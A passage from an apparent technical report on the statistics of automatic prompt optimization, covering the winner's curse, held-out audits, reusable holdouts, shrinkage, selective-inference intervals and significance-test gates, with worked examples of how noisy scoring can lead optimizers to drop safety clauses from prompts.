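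The GEPA runs allow a very rough estimate of how often one optimizer keeps weakened safety rules for one prompt. GEPA produced two relaxed versions of the credential rules in three runs, or 0.67 per run. If it keeps 18% of them, as it does with proposals in general, an average run adds about 0.12 weakened versions to its pool. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.43. Fewer would reach the returned prompt, which is only one member of the pool. Han and Kim's count of two lost phrases in 63 also suggests a low rate in short runs.

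Neither figure applies directly to a deployed system. An optimizer that runs every week for a year gives its proposer many more chances to drop a rule than the experiments did, and a developer who asks for shorter or cheaper prompts encourages the kind of trimming that So and colleagues saw from their cost-cutting proposer. Proposers that mostly add text, as GEPA often does, may go a long time without dropping a rule. A company could measure its own rate by counting how many candidates, including rejected ones, omit or narrow each safety clause. This requires saving every candidate, which the company may already do.

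## Re-scoring the winner on held-out tasks

A lucky validation score does not carry over to new tasks. A developer can therefore find out how much of a gain is real by scoring the winning prompt again on tasks that the optimizer never used. This works well once, but if the developer keeps reusing the same held-out tasks, they gradually become a second validation set.

### Why one fresh score is unbiased

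Unlike validation tasks, held-out tasks play no part in choosing the winner. By the time the developer scores the winner w on them, its text is fixed, and the tasks are a random sample of those it could meet. If D′ is its measured gain over the seed on these tasks and Δ_w its true gain, then

average of D′, given that w won = Δ_w

This holds no matter how many candidates the optimizer tried or how lucky the winner was. In the example with 16 rewrites and 50 tasks, the winner's apparent gain averages 7.1 points on the validation set and zero on held-out tasks.

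The developer should score the seed on the same held-out tasks as the winner. These tasks may be harder or easier than the validation tasks, so comparing the winner's held-out score with the seed's validation score would mix that difference in difficulty into the measured gain.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. Hu and Tang measured this in 151 optimization runs with 16 validation tasks each. They took the prompt in use after 19 rounds and estimated its gain over the starting instruction, first from the run's own validation scores and then from an audit that scored only these two prompts on tasks the run had not used. They compared both estimates with the gain on 300 other held-out tasks, and repeated the analysis for runs with larger validation sets. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points, a measure of typical error that includes both bias and noise.

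| Estimate of the gain | 16 validation tasks | 64 validation tasks | 256 validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit on 16 tasks | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 tasks | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 validation tasks, the runs' own estimates were 10.8 points too high on average. The 64-task audit removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-task run uses to score candidates. With 256 validation tasks, the runs' own estimates were only 1.8 points too high on average, and their typical error was smaller than the 64-task audit's.

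The true gain in the 151 runs averaged 6.2 points, about the same as the audit's typical error. An audit of this size can detect a false gain of 15 points, but it can't show whether a prompt improved by 3 points.

Held-out tasks also have to differ in content from the other tasks. Hu and Tang found that 12 of their 600 held-out TREC questions had exact copies in the pool that supplied the other tasks. Removing them barely changed the results.

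### How the bias comes back

Even one decision based on the held-out score brings back some of the bias. Suppose a developer scores a winner with no true gain on 64 held-out tasks and deploys it only if it beats the seed. If 16% of the tasks are discordant, the standard error is 5 points. The winner passes a little less than half the time, and when it does, its held-out gain averages about 4 points. If the developer instead runs the optimizer ten times and keeps the winner that scores best on those 64 tasks, the expected overstatement is 5.4 points.

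The bias can grow much larger when earlier held-out results influence what the developer tries next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this by generating 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the held-out records. A single score from 10,000 records has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so almost all of the excess over 50% came from reusing the held-out set.

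Public leaderboards have the same weakness. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competitor who submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that get more than half the answers right, and submits their majority vote. The vote's apparent advantage over guessing on n test cases grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). A developer who combines phrases from the prompts that did best on the held-out set does something similar by accident.

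Readers can sometimes detect this kind of reuse from very specific wording in the final prompt, but in other cases they have almost no way to tell. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) gives two sensible-looking prompts for the same planning problems. One asks the model to reason step by step as a planner, and the other asks it to narrate the plan as a story. The model solved 3 of 10 tasks with the first prompt and 8 of 10 with the second, because the first had been deliberately revised to score badly and the second to score well. Part of that 50-point difference is probably also luck, given the repeated revision and only ten tasks.

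### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls what an analyst can learn from the held-out set. It can be applied to prompts.

1. Compute the prompt's average score on the training tasks and on the held-out tasks.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
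3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out task, an approach borrowed from privacy research, where it is called differential privacy. With high probability, every answer stays within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out, even if the developer bases each new prompt on all the earlier answers. The number of held-out tasks needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a developer with a large set can ask very many questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

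However, the proof needs very large samples. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem's formula requires about 5.5 million held-out tasks. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use. In their experiment with random data, a threshold of 4 points and 10,000 held-out records were enough to prevent the overfitting. But a prompt developer may have only 64 held-out tasks. At 80% accuracy, scores from two separate sets of 64 tasks differ by more than 4 points over half the time by chance alone, so the budget would soon run out.

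### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler algorithm for competitions, where only the best score so far has to be accurate. Applied to prompts, it has three steps.

1. Score the new prompt on the held-out tasks.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a set step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again, so the developer does not learn how close the new prompt came.

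After k prompts have been scored on n held-out tasks, the published score is, with high probability, within an error of order (log k / n)^(1/3) of the best true score so far. This guarantee holds even if every prompt depends on all the earlier published scores. Halving the error takes eight times as many tasks, or between five and six times as many with the randomized version in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017). According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the required number of tasks also grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. A team would therefore weaken the protection if each member consulted the held-out set through their own Ladder.

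For 100 prompts and 64 tasks, (log k / n)^(1/3) is about 0.42, or 42 points, so the guarantee is of little use for such a small set. A practical version of the Ladder sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new prompt and the best one. Blum and Hardt tested it on 1,785 submissions to a real competition, where it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. It also kept the bias small when they attacked it with random guesses.

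In the shop example, the candidate without the email check gained 3 points with a standard error of 3.6. The practical Ladder would have rejected it because the gain was smaller than the required step of one standard error, and the assistant would still ask for the email address. But with 16 equally good rewrites and 50 tasks, at least one rewrite would clear that step in roughly two rounds out of three. The Ladder limits what a developer can learn from repeated scoring, but the best of 16 rewrites often gains more than one standard error by chance.

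### Hiding tasks from the optimizer

Some current tools restrict which tasks the optimizer can read. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam et al., 2026) describes a system in which the coding agent Claude Code revises prompts and, where the developer allows it, other parts of a multi-step program. The agent can inspect individual training cases but receives only aggregate scores for the validation and test sets. A second agent checks each proposal for leaked data before the system runs it.

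This prevents the proposer from writing instructions that fit particular validation tasks. It does not remove the winner's curse, because FAPO still compares up to 50 variants per run by their validation scores. Kassianik and colleagues therefore report the winner's score on the test set. Aggregate test scores remain unbiased only if they never influence which variant the agent keeps or tries next.

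### Choosing on one half, confirming on the other

An optimizer could also check each rewrite on fresh tasks before accepting it. In select-then-confirm, it chooses the best rewrite on one half of the validation set and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. Hu and Tang tested this rule in their pre-registered study. With 16 validation tasks, the real gain over whole runs was 1.6 points lower than under greedy acceptance (standard error 1.2), and select-then-confirm did better in only nine of 32 paired runs. With the 7B model on TREC, it gained 7.6 points, compared with 14.0 for greedy acceptance.

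The rule made fewer mistakes than greedy acceptance. It accepted 31 rewrites, five of which lowered held-out accuracy, while greedy acceptance took 69, including 19 harmful ones. But it rejected many improvements, because splitting 16 tasks in half leaves only eight in each half. The table shows how often each rule accepts a single rewrite with 16% discordant items, assuming fresh tasks.

| True effect of the rewrite | Greedy acceptance, 16 tasks | Select-then-confirm, 8 + 8 tasks |
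|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 20% | 4% |
| None | 37% | 10% |
| +5 points | 57% | 20% |

This caution helps protect a safety clause that does not affect the task score, because an edit that deletes the clause passes about a quarter as often. But a real 5-point improvement also passes only about a third as often.

Reusing the tasks also weakens the check. After the first accepted rewrite, the incumbent has won on both halves, so neither is fresh. The final validation scores in these runs were still 10 to 18 points too high. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 fresh tasks each, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average select-then-confirm decision raised it by 0.06.

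A looser version of the rule protects safety clauses less well. The gate that So and colleagues tested used 40 fresh tasks per round and accepted a new prompt if it did no worse on either half of the tasks and better on at least one half. In their credential experiment, this gate accepted 44% of the proposed deletions, compared with 48% under greedy acceptance. Two of its six runs ended unprotected, compared with five of six under greedy acceptance, but six runs per gate are too few to measure the difference precisely.

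When tasks are scarce, it is usually better to set some aside for one final audit than to split them in every round. The search may lose little from having fewer tasks. Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* that cutting OPRO's random task sets to at most half their size, and in some cases to less than a third, lowered average test accuracy only from 66.3% to 65.7%. Choosing the tasks deliberately, for example by favouring hard ones, raised the average for small sets to as much as 67.8%. The audit tasks should still be a random sample, because hard tasks alone do not show how a prompt performs on ordinary ones.

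### Putting the clause back

An audit of the winner measures all its edits together. To find out what a deleted safety clause costs, the developer can compare three prompts on the same fresh tasks:

- the winning prompt as the optimizer returned it
- the winning prompt with the clause restored and nothing else changed
- the winning prompt with a neutral sentence of equal length in the same place

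The third prompt is a control for length and wording, since any added sentence can change a model's answers. The shop's email check has 20 words, so a neutral replacement of the same length could be "The shop sells garden tools, lamps and kitchen goods, and its offices are on the second floor of the building." If both sentences lower the score by the same amount, the content of the check is probably not the problem, and a shorter version or a different position may avoid the drop. If only the email check lowers the score, the drop probably comes from what the check makes the assistant do.

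Researchers already use similar controls. To study how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced the earlier replies with neutral text of the same word count. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced a character profile with mismatched text, keeping the prompt at about 514 tokens, but warns that the replacement may have introduced contradictory cues. Even a neutral sentence may affect the results, so it is safer to test several, and to test more than one wording of the clause.

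The number of tasks depends on the smallest cost the developer wants to detect. Let Δ be that cost and q the share of discordant items between the prompts with and without the clause. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true cost of Δ (its power), the approximate number of tasks is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (q − Δ²) / Δ²

The first number in brackets sets the false-alarm rate and the second sets the power.

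| True cost of the clause | Tasks needed, 16% discordant | Tasks needed, 8% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 190 |
| 2 points | 2,470 | 1,230 |
| 1 point | 9,900 | 4,900 |

Running all three prompts takes 1,170 runs on 390 tasks and 7,410 runs on 2,470 tasks. Restoring one sentence may change fewer answers than a complete rewrite would, in which case fewer tasks and runs are needed. If the model samples its answers at random, the developer can run one prompt twice to see how much of the disagreement comes from sampling rather than from the clause.

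A 64-task audit is far too small for this test. With 16% of tasks discordant, it would detect a real 5-point drop in score only about one time in four at the 5% level, so failing to find a drop would be weak evidence that there is none. With 390 tasks, a measured difference of zero would rule out a drop of more than about 3.3 points at the same level.

The test needs tasks that were not used to choose the winner, and the developer should fix their number in advance. Adding tasks until the safety clause appears to lower the score would be another way of selecting a lucky result.

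### What ordinary tasks cannot measure

Even a very precise test of this kind measures only how much the clause lowers the score. If one shop customer in 1,000 is an impostor, a random sample of 390 chats has only a 32% chance of including any, and the shop's metric does not penalize paying an impostor who does appear.

Held-out scoring could show that the 3-point gain from dropping the email check was luck, which would remove the apparent reason for deleting it. It could also confirm that the check does lower the score, by 2 points. The result would be the same whether the check stopped every fraud or none. Measuring the harm it prevents requires chats in which someone tries to collect another customer's refund, and even in these, removing the check won't change the outcome if a second safeguard still blocks the payment.

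## Estimates of gain that correct for selection

A held-out audit needs tasks that the optimizer never used, and a developer may have none to spare. The optimizer's log can partly make up for this if it contains every candidate's result on every task. The developer can use these results to estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck and subtract that amount.

### Shrinking the lead

In the noise model behind the 16-rewrite example, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is, on average, s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true gains and e is that of the private error. Multiplying the lead by this share, a method called shrinkage, estimates the true lead. Suppose the true gains of the 16 rewrites have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the private error is 4 points as before. The share is 4/20, or 0.2, so the expected lead of 7.9 points shrinks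 to 1.6. With 200 validation tasks instead of 50, the private error halves and the share rises to 0.5. The winner's expected lead falls to 5.0 points, but 2.5 of them are real.

The developer can estimate both quantities from the log. The private error, e, is calculated from how often pairs of candidates disagree. The variance of the candidates' measured gains within a round is s² + e², so subtracting e² gives an estimate of s². If the result is negative, the developer sets s to zero and attributes the whole lead to luck.

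Hu and Tang tested the formula on runs in which they had scored every candidate on 600 held-out tasks. They used some of these tasks as a mock validation set, picked each round's best candidate on it, and remeasured that candidate's lead on the rest. With 16 mock validation tasks, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the mock set, depending on the model and dataset. Across nine settings and mock set sizes from 8 to 256, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average.

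That check used held-out results to compute the share. When Hu and Tang estimated it from the log alone, the average error was 0.10, close enough to bring the winners' average lead within 0.6 points of its held-out value. Without shrinkage, the gap was 5.0 points on 16 tasks. A single run gives a much rougher estimate. With 16 tasks, the estimated share had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 across runs, which is large for a number between 0 and 1.

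Shrinkage works less well for estimating the total gain of a long run. With 16 validation tasks, shrinking every accepted gain cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error fell only from 15.5 to 10.7 points. An audit on 16 fresh tasks does equally well. With 256 validation tasks, shrinkage raised the typical error slightly, from 4.7 to 5.3 points.

After shrinkage, the estimates were still off on average, from 8.5 points too low in one setting to 5.8 points too high in another. Shrinkage removed too much of the estimated gain on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. It corrects only the differences between candidates, so it does not remove any luck that all of them share on a reused validation set.

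### The Bayes adoption threshold

A corrected estimate can also decide whether to replace the incumbent. Hu and Tang derive the rule that maximizes the expected true improvement in a single round. It combines a candidate's measured gain with a prior, which is a description of what rewrites usually achieve: their average true effect μ and their spread s. The rule accepts the top candidate only if its estimated true gain is above zero. If the candidates share no error, this is the same as requiring

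measured gain > −μ · e² / s²

The table gives this threshold in points for an error of 4 points.

| Average true effect of a rewrite | Threshold if true spread is 2 | Threshold if true spread is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 |
| −2 | 8 | 2 |
| −5 | 20 | 5 |

The threshold for accepting a rewrite rises when most rewrites are harmful, because a high score is then more likely to come from a lucky bad rewrite than from a good one. It also rises when the rewrites barely differ or the scores are noisy. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average rewrite neither helps nor harms.

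When candidates share an error, the winner's lead over its rivals matters more than its gain over the incumbent. Suppose rewrites truly lose 2 points on average, their true gains have a spread of 2 points, and the shared and private errors each have a spread of 4 points. In one round of 16 rewrites, the winner gains 9 points and the average rewrite gains 3. The high average suggests that the incumbent had bad luck on these tasks, and the winner's estimated true gain is −0.7 points. If the winner gains 9 points in another round but the average rewrite loses 2, the estimate is +0.2 points and the rule accepts the winner.

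To use this rule, Hu and Tang estimated the prior from pilot runs with a large evaluation set, separately for the first round and later rounds. For the 1.5B model on TREC, the average rewrite gained 5.6 points in the first round and lost 9.4 points in later rounds, where the spread was 7.1 points. With 16 tasks, 16% of them discordant, and no shared error, the threshold for later rounds would be 18.6 points. A rewrite would have to solve at least three more tasks than the incumbent, whereas greedy acceptance requires only one more.

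In single decisions on 16 fresh tasks, this calibrated gate outperformed greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision (95% interval 0.60 to 0.93), mainly because it accepted a rewrite in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44%. The rewrites it accepted were harmful about as often (59% compared with 58%). With 128 tasks, its advantage was only 0.08 points.

Over whole runs with 16 reused tasks, the gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (p = 0.06, 95% interval −4.3 to 0.1) and did better in only 10 of 32 paired runs. It accepted 50 rewrites, and 15 of them were harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance. Its worst result was on GSM8K, where its prior was based on one pilot run and it ended 5.7 points behind.

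Reusing the tasks may explain part of the difference between single decisions and whole runs. An incumbent with an inflated score is already hard to beat, and a calibrated threshold makes it harder, so the gate may reject real improvements. Hu and Tang did not isolate this cause.

Estimating the prior during the run instead of from a pilot worked worse. In an exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 tasks, a gate that did this ended 6.2 points below greedy acceptance in three runs. Hu and Tang attribute this to estimating the spread from a handful of candidates. In one development run, the estimated spread collapsed and the gate accepted rewrites that had scored worse than the incumbent. With a spread of zero, the rule gives the scores no weight and uses only the average effect. A pilot with another model on the same task still improved single decisions, but a pilot on another task gave no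 advantage over an ordinary significance test.

### Confidence intervals for a winner

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of an estimate. For the best-scoring of 16 equally good candidates with independent errors, it contains the true value only 67% of the time. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops intervals that correct for this selection without requiring a prior. One of its examples is choosing the job-training program with the highest estimated effect on earnings.

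Their conditional interval is valid for each possible winner separately. Over many repetitions of the experiment, it would contain prompt 7's true accuracy in 95% of the repetitions that prompt 7 wins, and the same holds for every other prompt. An unconditional interval contains the winner's true accuracy in 95% of all repetitions, but it may do so in less than 95% of those won by a particular prompt, for example one that rarely wins.

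A conditional interval accounts for the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If errors are independent, the winner's score then follows a normal distribution truncated below at the runner-up's score. The interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would be unsurprising under this truncated distribution. The matching point estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

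Suppose the winning prompt solved 84 of 100 tasks, and the errors in the prompts' scores are independent, each with a standard error of 4 points. The ordinary 95% interval for the winner is 76% to 92%. Estimates and intervals that condition on this prompt having won also depend on the runner-up's score.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 84.0% | 76% to 92% |
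| 80% | 82.7% | 68% to 92% |
| 83% | 73.7% | 25% to 90% |

When the runner-up is far behind, the correction changes almost nothing. In a close race, the interval becomes uselessly wide. A much worse prompt that won by luck would probably also have scored just above 83%, so the score of 84% cannot rule out a low true accuracy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that such intervals can even be infinitely long. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of p-values. The conditional test calls the winner better than a baseline at the 10% level only if the winner's p-value is less than a tenth of the runner-up's. A winner with a p-value of 0.01 would fail if the runner-up had 0.05.

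Similar rewrites often have similar scores, so conditional intervals will often be too wide to help a prompt developer. A simpler unconditional method, projection, widens the intervals for all candidates until they all contain their true values at once 95% of the time, then reports the winner's interval. With 16 independent candidates, this requires 2.95 standard errors on each side, so the interval in the example is 72% to 96% however close the other candidates' scores are. That is much narrower than 25% to 90%, but wider than necessary when the winner is clear.

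Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid of the two. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), it first builds intervals for all candidates at once, then applies the conditional correction, assuming that the winner's interval contains its true value. This keeps the result from becoming extremely wide when the top candidates have similar scores. However, *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid guarantees only unconditional coverage.

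The calculation must account for correlated errors between prompts scored on the same tasks. All the candidates must also exist before anyone sees any of their validation scores. This is true in the first round of a run, but not in later rounds that reuse tasks or in GEPA's pool, where earlier scores determine which prompts get rewritten.

### SIREN

SIREN, a method from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, takes a different approach for candidates from an adaptive search. It starts after the search ends.

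1. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts from the search. In the experiments, it had six or ten prompts.
2. A separate pool of tasks, which the search did not use, is split at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each prompt's accuracy on the scoring half, written as a number a between 0 and 1, becomes a weight proportional to exp(a/τ). A small τ (tau) gives nearly all the weight to the best prompt, while a large τ spreads it out.
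4. The method scores every prompt on the held-out half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten times in the experiments, and averages the results.
6. A multiplier bootstrap supplies the confidence interval. For each task, SIREN calculates how much the task influenced the estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It multiplies these influences by random numbers and adds them up, 2,000 times over. The spread of the sums measures the uncertainty, without another run of the optimizer.

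The weights are soft because choosing only the top prompt makes the estimate jump when two prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, 95% intervals based on only the top prompt covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft weights.

SIREN estimates how well a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist, with these weights, would do on fresh tasks. This can differ considerably from the winning prompt's accuracy. The main experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten prompts solves 40% of the tasks and the others each solve 30%, the best one gets a weight of only 10.9%.

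The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, eleven open models, and two optimizers (random search and DSPy) at four budgets. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between each of three reported scores and a reference value for the soft-weighted choice. The middle column comes from picking the top prompt on one part of the pool and scoring it on the other, over ten splits.

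| Subject and optimizer | Winner's score | Top prompt, held-out score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The winner's score agreed with this reference on whether the tuned system beat the default in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN agreed in 167. But much of the gap comes from a real difference in prompt quality rather than luck. The top prompt's held-out score, which has no winner's bias, was also well above the reference in three of the four rows, because the top prompt is better than a nearly random draw from the shortlist. SIREN is also close to the reference almost by construction, since the reference comes from 100,000 splits of the same recorded scores.

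*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* also compares each method with fresh-data results for the quantity it is meant to estimate. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right answer in 165 of 176 cases. The pools contained more than 1,000 questions, enough to make the winner's curse small.

A simulation gives clearer evidence that SIREN removes the bias. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 tasks, the winner's score was 4.0 points too high on average, while SIREN's estimate was 0.3 points too low. Because the candidates were equally good, the choice of weights did not affect the true value.

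SIREN's guarantees apply only to the frozen shortlist, not to prompts that another run of the optimizer might have found. The paper leaves fully open-ended search to future work. SIREN also requires tasks that the search did not use. A developer who has such tasks can score the winning prompt on them to learn how well it works, which is more useful to know.

### Six ways to report the best of many

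*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, the August 2026 preprint that measured the bias in large pools of similar prompts, compares six ways to report a winner:

- the uncorrected score
- a single split, which chooses the prompt on one part of the validation set and scores it on the other
- cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the parts so that every task serves both purposes, and averages the results
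- a bootstrap, which imitates the selection on resampled tasks to estimate the bias, then subtracts it
- a correction based on the number of candidates
- the same correction based on the effective number of independent candidates

The preprint evaluates these estimates by bias, mean squared error and the coverage of their 90% intervals. The correction based on the effective number beat the one based on the full number on all three measures, and no other method had a lower mean squared error. The correction based on the full number overcorrected so much that it was worse than no correction.

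A rough calculation shows why. Corrections of this type usually subtract the standard error times √(2 ln K), an upper bound on κ_K. With 100 candidates and a standard error of 5 points, they subtract 15.2 points, but the bias measured in the preprint on Subj with 100 candidates and 100 examples was 8.8. Replacing 100 with an effective number of 3 gives 7.4 points. The match is closer partly because the bound is loose, since the exact value of κ for three candidates would subtract only 4.2 points, less than half the bias.

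The preprint estimates the effective number of candidates in two ways. The first calculates (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the candidates' results. This equals the number of candidates if their results are uncorrelated and equally variable, and 1 if their results are identical. The second finds how many independent candidates would have produced the observed gap between the winner's score and its true accuracy. The two estimates agreed, but the preprint compared them on only three classification tasks and two small models, so the correction still needs testing on agents and longer prompts.

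### What a correction does to the credit for a deletion

In the earlier example of a round in which half the rewrites lacked a safety clause, the winner lacked the clause and solved 39 of 50 tasks, while the seed solved 35, so the logged gain was 8 points. The scores of the 16 rewrites have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, less than the private error of 4 points, so the estimated true spread is zero. Shrinkage therefore removes the winner's entire lead over the other rewrites and leaves only the average rewrite's gain over the seed, 0.25 points. Even if the developer assumed a true spread of 2 points, the corrected gain would be only 1.8 points.

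Correcting the gain does not by itself keep the safety clause in the prompt. If the average rewrite is neutral, shrinkage makes a positive measured gain smaller but never negative, so a rule that requires a positive corrected gain accepts nearly the same rewrites as greedy acceptance. For the correction to help, the prior has to reflect that most rewrites are harmful. If rewrites lose 2 points on average and their true effects have a spread of 2, greedy acceptance replaces the incumbent in about nine rounds out of ten, while the Bayes rule does so in about one in six. If half the rewrites omit a clause that doesn't affect the score, its chance of disappearing in one round is about 45% under greedy acceptance and 8% under the Bayes rule.

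An unconditional 95% interval for the winner's gain can cover the true value less than 95% of the time in rounds where the winner lacks the safety clause, as long as higher coverage in the other rounds makes up for it. A conditional interval has 95% coverage whichever prompt wins, and therefore also for the clause-free winners as a group, but when the top scores are close it would be too wide to support any claim about the effect of deleting the clause.

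All these corrections apply to whole prompts, so even a corrected gain of 1.8 points could come from any of the winner's edits. To estimate the clause's own effect, the developer can shrink the difference in average score between rewrites with and without it. The eight without the clause scored 0.5 points higher on average, with a standard error of 2 points. If deleting such a clause typically changes the true score by about 1 point in either direction, the real share of that difference is 1²/(1² + 2²), or 0.2. The estimated benefit of deleting the clause is then 0.1 points, compared with the 8 points in the log.

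## Significance tests and corrections for many comparisons

Shrinkage corrects the reported gain but often doesn't change which prompt the optimizer chooses. A significance test can change that choice, because the optimizer replaces its current prompt only if chance alone would rarely give the candidate such a large lead.

### The exact McNemar test

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the candidate prompt is no better than the incumbent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed, if the two prompts were equally good. The gate accepts the candidate only if the p-value is below a chosen level α, usually 5%. At that level, a candidate with no real advantage passes a single test on fresh tasks at most 5% of the time.

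When both prompts run on the same tasks, the usual choice is the exact McNemar test. It ignores the tasks on which the prompts agree and treats each discordant item as the flip of a fair coin. If the candidate wins w of m discordant items, then

p = [C(m, w) + C(m, w + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. In the shop example, the rewrite without the email check won eight of 13 discordant chats, so p = 0.29 and a McNemar gate would have kept the old prompt. Five wins without a loss give p = 0.031 and four give 0.063, so a candidate with fewer than five discordant items can never pass.

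### Hundreds of tests in one run

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a greedy optimizer to a researcher who tries many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever reaches significance. Testing every candidate at the 5% level reduces this problem but does not remove it. If 16 equally good candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 56% of the time, and with 100 candidates, over 99% of the time.

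Statisticians use two measures of error for a group of tests. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false acceptances among all acceptances, counted as zero if there are none. When no candidate is truly better, every acceptance is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate is more lenient. If a run accepts 40 rewrites and 5% of them are false, two rewrites passed by luck. That may be tolerable for changes in wording, but one of the two could have dropped the email check. The familywise rate is therefore the better measure when rewrites delete safety clauses.

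The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate to α by testing each of K candidates at the level α/K. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the K chances of error add up to at most α. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It can accept more candidates than Bonferroni, but this doesn't help an optimizer that installs only one winner per round, because both methods compare the smallest p-value with α/K.

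*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, a 2026 paper, uses the same kind of additive bound. Its plan fixed the tests in advance and limited the chance of any false result to 10.2%. The tests also needed many repetitions, since in an earlier trial with eight random seeds per task, the differences between tasks were almost entirely noise. With 48 seeds per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of episodes and the original 41.6% (95% interval for the gain, 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points).

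### The example with 16 rewrites and 50 tasks

In the running example, 16 rewrites are compared with an equally good seed prompt on 50 tasks, and each rewrite's result differs from the seed's on about eight of them (the discordant tasks). The Bonferroni level is 0.05/16, or 0.0031. A rewrite that won all eight discordant tasks would fail, with p = 0.0039, while one that won nine out of nine would pass, with p = 0.0020. But in 59% of comparisons there are eight discordant tasks or fewer, so the rewrite cannot pass even if it wins all of them.

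The table compares three gates, again assuming that half the rewrites omit a safety clause that does not affect the score. The last column is for a single rewrite whose true solve rate is 10 percentage points higher.

| Gate | Rounds that replace the equally good seed | Rounds that lose the clause | Chance that a real 10-point gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 94% | 47% | 95% |
| McNemar at 5% | about 16% | about 8% | 40% |
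| McNemar with Bonferroni | under 1% | under 0.4% | 6% |

The corrected test protects the safety clause but also rejects nearly every real improvement. To detect a 10-point gain 80% of the time at the Bonferroni level, the optimizer would need about 190 tasks, and for a 5-point gain it would need about 810. Correcting for a whole run of 20 rounds, with 320 candidates, is even harder, because a rewrite would need 13 wins and no losses on a round's tasks.

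Hu and Tang point out that the nominal level of a McNemar test holds for one fixed candidate on new tasks. Choosing the best of several candidates before testing breaks that condition, and so does reusing the tasks in later rounds. The Bonferroni correction corrects for the choice among candidates but not for the reuse. The test becomes stricter than its nominal level if luck raised the incumbent prompt's score on the reused tasks, and it may become more lenient if the proposer has learned from them.

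### PACE: testing by betting

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, can stop a comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary p-value does not allow this. A developer who checks it after every task and stops when it first falls below 5% gets many chances to catch a lucky streak. PACE instead bets on the discordant items:

1. The gate starts with a wealth E of 1.
2. It runs both prompts on a task and moves on if they get the same result.
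3. On a discordant item, it bets a fraction λ of its wealth that the candidate wins. A win multiplies E by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ.
4. It accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α. If the tasks run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

By default λ is 0.5 and α is 0.05, so each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the gate accepts once the wealth reaches 20.

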